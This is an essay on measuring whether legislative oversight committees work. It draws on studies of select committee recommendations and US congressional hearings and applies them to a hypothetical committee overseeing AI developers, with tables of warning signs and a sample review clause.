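Committees tend to report how much they did. In the year to November 2025, the Business and Trade Committee held 34 evidence sessions, heard more than 250 witnesses in public, sent over 60 letters and published 11 reports. These figures don't show how many letters got a full answer or whether anyone acted on the reports. A committee could also raise them by holding more, shorter sessions and splitting long reports in two.

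Publicity is also a poor measure of whether a committee works. Several Commons committees became much better known between 2010 and 2015, but it is less clear whether their impact on government also grew, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*.

### Following recommendations

A better method is to trace what happened to a sample of the committee's recommendations. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell did this for seven Commons select committees in *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013). They sampled reports from 1997 to 2010, graded each recommendation by how much change it would require, and read the government's reply. Then they looked for evidence that the government had done what the committee recommended.

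The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the calls for significant change also succeeded.

A committee could raise its success rate by recommending only easy changes. Suppose one committee recommends 30 small changes and gets 15 of them, while another recommends 30 significant changes and gets 10. The first has the higher rate, 50% against 33%, but the second has probably achieved more.

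Small samples also make acceptance rates hard to compare. If a new committee makes 40 recommendations in two years and the government accepts 16, the acceptance rate is 40%, but the margin of error runs from about 25% to 55%, which is too wide to show whether the committee does better than other committees.

It is also hard to know whether a committee deserves the credit for a change. In November 2026 the UK Statistics Authority accepted in full the findings of the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, and the government agreed to reconsider how the statistics office is led. But the committee acknowledges in *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026) that two earlier reviews had already asked for that. The committee's pressure may have been decisive, or officials may already have been ready to give in. Its chair secured a promise of regular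 updates, which will at least show whether the changes happen.

Benton and Russell also interviewed ministers, officials, MPs and committee staff, and found kinds of influence that counting recommendations would miss. Committees drew attention to neglected subjects, brought evidence together and helped to settle disputes between departments. Officials also made decisions more carefully when they expected to defend them to a committee. An AI developer might likewise run an extra safety test in August because its executives have a hearing in October. The committee would not have recommended the test, and might not learn of it unless it later asked engineers what the hearing had changed.

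A clerk could repeat this kind of study by drawing a random sample of recommendations before looking at the results. Two people should grade each recommendation separately and note who else had already asked for the same thing.

### What hearings change

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, tested whether US congressional hearings improve what agencies do. They used improper payments as their measure, meaning payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Both parties want fewer of them, and auditors estimate the rate from a sample of past payments, so researchers can compare agencies over time.

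An agency's rate of improper payments fell slightly in the years after its officials testified about them. The average effect of hearings was about a tenth of the 1% annual fall in a programme's rate that the White House budget office has called a success. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five laws.

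Committees don't choose their witnesses at random, so agencies that were about to improve anyway could have produced the same pattern. Ban and Hill examined pre-hearing trends and found no sign of this, though they couldn't rule it out.

The rate also appeared to rise in the year of the hearing. Ban and Hill concluded from the transcripts that officials had probably started looking harder and found errors they used to miss. The same could easily happen with AI incidents. Suppose outsiders discover six of the ten incidents in a committee's first year, and developers report the other four. In the second year, developers report 21 of 25 incidents. The total has more than doubled, but outsiders found only four, down from six, so better reporting is a likelier explanation than worse safety. A committee should record who found each incident and how long the developer took to disclose it, as well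 as the total.

Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, using a dataset of more than 14,000 agency actions that a committee might have wanted to investigate. He found that hearings were most likely when Congress could credibly threaten new legislation. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, he concludes that hearings work and advises that committees should resemble the whole chamber and have overlapping jurisdictions.

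The two studies' findings may differ because an agency can stop one objectionable practice more easily than it can fix thousands of payment errors. If so, an AI committee should have more success asking a developer to disconnect a test environment from the internet than asking it to improve its safety culture.

More hearings aren't always better, either. Marvel and McGrath, in *Congress as manager*, argue that oversight risks damaging an agency's morale and, in the long run, its work. That risk is serious for a small testing centre that already struggles to keep its staff.

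### The Commons looks at its own committees

Judging whether a committee works requires knowing what it is for. Commons select committees have a list of core tasks, which the Liaison Committee first agreed in 2002. The House of Commons Library's *Select Committees* records revisions in 2012, 2019 and 2024, though the House itself last approved a list in January 2013. According to UK Parliament's *Liaison Sub-Committee on Core Tasks of Select Committees*, the Liaison Committee appointed the sub-committee on 23 June 2026, and the sub-committee began an inquiry into the tasks on 15 September.

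The best-known older tasks concern government departments, so they poorly fit a committee that mainly wants to question companies. In 2019 the Liaison Committee proposed adding organisations "with significant power over the lives of citizens", a description that fits frontier developers. But the Hansard Society's *The 2019 Liaison Committee report on the Commons select committee system* also reports the Liaison Committee's complaint that committees could not enforce their powers against a witness who refused to come. A reviewer should not blame a committee's members for being unable to compel a witness to attend.

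Liam Byrne, whose business committee questioned the AI developers, chaired a session of the new inquiry. Head Topics' *UK Select Committees Form New Liaison Sub-Committee to Examine Their Own Operations*, a summary of a Daily Mail article, gives a brief and rather scornful account of the session. Hannah White of the Institute for Government suggested expanding the scrutiny unit, a pool of specialists that committees share. Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative MP, wanted committees to have more resources and powers and to help devise policy. Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, proposed involving the public through crowd-sourcing, and Byrne explored having a panel of 10,000 citizens serve all the committees.

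White's suggestion would help most with AI. The business, science and human rights committees all need someone who can read a model evaluation, and none has enough work or money for a full technical team. But after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, all three would want the same specialists in the same week, so the shared unit would need a rule about which committee to help first.

Jenkin's idea is riskier because a committee that helps design a testing regime will later have to say whether that regime works. Critics of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained about a similar double role. The citizens could tell MPs which risks they are willing to accept, but they could not reconstruct an attack from server logs.

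Under an earlier Liaison Committee proposal, described by Local Government Lawyer, committees would ask what any government strategy should achieve, by when, how and with what resources. These are also good questions to ask about a new committee. If its founding resolution commits it only to "oversee AI", a reviewer has nothing to compare its work with.

### Signs of overload

An overloaded committee usually leaves a trail in its own files:

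| Sign | Data to collect | Innocent explanation to rule out | Change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low attendance | Who was in the room for each hour of a hearing | Votes or other committees at the same time | Seats: replace absent members before adding any |
| Unread filings | Dates when each filing arrived, when staff summarised it and when a member read it | Duplicates and routine notices | Staff |
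| Late reports | Weeks between the last evidence and publication | A witness who delayed the evidence | Staff |
| Unanswered follow-up | Each promise by a witness, its due date and every reminder | A company that refused despite reminders | Staff |

Ministers can cause delays that look like the committee's fault. The chair of the Liaison Committee complained in the *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026) that the Home Affairs Committee had struggled to get regular sessions with the Home Secretary. The Liaison Committee expects each secretary of state to appear at least three times a year and asked the government to avoid cancelling at short notice. The Leader promised in the *Response from the Leader of the House in relation to Ministerial availability* (2026) to remind ministers of their obligations, and gave 15 September as the date of the Home Secretary's next appearance.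 By recording who cancelled each session and when, a clerk can separate such delays from the committee's own.

### Signs of capture

A captured committee may have excellent attendance and publish on time, so a reviewer has to look at what it concluded and how.

| Sign | Data to collect | Innocent explanation to rule out | Change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on company witnesses | The source of every main finding | Only the company knew the facts | Staff: hire an investigator to find other sources |
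| Softened findings | Each draft, with the name of whoever proposed a change | New evidence or a factual correction | Terms: give the developer a different lead member |
| Staff moving to developers | Employers for two years after departure, and the last cases each person handled | Few other employers need these skills | Staff: add a waiting period to contracts |

A working committee checks company witnesses' answers against logs, former employees' accounts or an outside assessor's findings. The number of company witnesses is a poor guide by itself, because an inquiry into OpenAI's test environment, for example, has to hear from OpenAI. If eight of the committee's ten main findings rest only on the company's word, it has mostly published the company's account.

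Comparing drafts makes it easier to recognise when a committee has softened its findings. Suppose a first draft says that a developer "failed to isolate" its test environment and the final report says that it "could further strengthen its controls". New logs received between the two may justify the change. But if the committee received only a letter from the company's lawyers, the lead member should have to explain the change to the other members.

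Departures are weaker evidence because the numbers are small. If two people out of seven join developers in one year, that could be chance. The reviewer should check whether either dropped questions about their future employer in the last few months before leaving.

### Signs of lost knowledge

| Sign | Data to collect | Innocent explanation to rule out | Change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated basic questions | Earlier transcripts in which a witness answered the same question | A deliberate test of whether the answer has changed | Staff: assign someone to the records |
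| Abandoned inquiries | Each open inquiry, its lead member and the last action taken | Another body took over, or an election intervened | Terms: stagger departures |

A member who repeats a question on purpose will usually mention the earlier answer or have it in the briefing. If neither the member nor the staff knew about that answer, the committee has lost knowledge it once had.

If a committee abandons inquiries within weeks of a lead member leaving, longer or better staggered terms might help. If it also abandons them when nobody has left, it probably has too few staff to keep them going.

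### An invented case

A hypothetical committee has eleven members and one technical specialist, and receives 48 safety filings a year from developers. After its first year, 28 of the filings are still unread and its main report is five months late. Members say they are too busy, so the chair asks for four more seats and gets them.

A year later, the number of unread filings has risen from 28 to 60. The specialist works 1,700 hours a year and had been spending 1,200 of them preparing hearings, which left 500 hours, enough for 20 filings at 25 hours each. In the second year, briefing new members at 25 hours each took 100 of those 500 hours, so the specialist got through only 16 of the 48 new filings. The other 32 were added to the backlog.

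The chair could have avoided this by looking at the dates on the filings. In the first year, each filing the specialist summarised waited eleven weeks for its summary, and a member then read it within four days. The committee was plainly short of staff. If the summaries had been ready in a week and then sat on members' desks for two months, the chair would have had reason to cut joint meetings or add seats, depending on the workload formula.

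A second specialist would have cleared the backlog even after the committee grew. Two specialists have 3,400 hours between them. Hearings and briefings take 1,300 hours, the second year's filings take 1,200, and the 28 filings left over from the first year take 700. That leaves 200 hours to chase unanswered questions. Without the backlog, that would rise to 900 hours in later years, and to 1,000 once the new members no longer need briefing.

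The Liaison Committee assumes that more questioners don't make a hearing deeper. It had 33 members in 2023, but only some attended each session with the prime minister, and a few chairs led the questioning on each topic. EIN Presswire's *The Liaison Committee* explains that a session with all the members would probably be superficial.

### Review clauses

A review clause commits the legislature to look at a committee's size, staff and terms on a set date and decide whether to change them. Without one, a bad rule can last a long time. The US Senate kept the eight-year limit on members' service on its intelligence committee for years after the committee wanted it removed.

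A committee is easier to change if its rules are in a chamber's own resolutions or standing orders. In June 2026 the British government agreed to seek a Commons committee to examine spending on nuclear weapons. The Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) says the committee will be set up under standing orders, so the Commons could later change its size with a vote. An Act of Parliament fixes the Intelligence and Security Committee at nine members, and only another Act can change that.

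Some bodies already have a set occasion for review. A select committee in the US House expires after two years unless the House renews it, and the European Commission sets the size of its AI panel before each term. *Everything you need to know about the Senedd's new committees* (Groves, 2026) reports that the Senedd's Business Committee discussed the remits and sizes of the other committees after the Welsh election in May 2026. The House of Lords Liaison Committee has a continuing duty to review committee work and consider whether members are available to do it. According to UK Parliament, it has published a review of activity in 2025–26.

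People outside the committee should review its work. In 2020 the Commons health committee commissioned independent experts to assess the government's progress on its promises, starting with subjects such as maternity and mental health care (*Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (2024)). A support agency could recruit a similar group to examine an AI committee's records.

For an AI committee in Congress, the clause could read:

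> Eighteen months after the committee first meets, the Government Accountability Office shall report on the committee's workload, independence and retained knowledge. Within sixty days of the report, the chamber shall vote on any change to the committee's staff budget or number of members. The committee shall have between nine and fifteen members, and no change in that number shall take effect before the next Congress.

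The delay in the last sentence is meant to stop a majority from removing critics during an inquiry. If the chamber fails to vote, the existing rules should continue, because a clause that closed the committee instead would give a developer's allies an easy way to get rid of it. The chamber should also avoid changing seats and staff at the same time unless it has to, because nobody could tell which change had helped.

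Eighteen months is too soon to judge a term cap of eight to twelve years, because nobody will have reached it and any turnover will have come from elections and resignations. The legislature should review terms separately, about two years after the first members reach their caps, when it can see how much of those members' knowledge their successors have kept.
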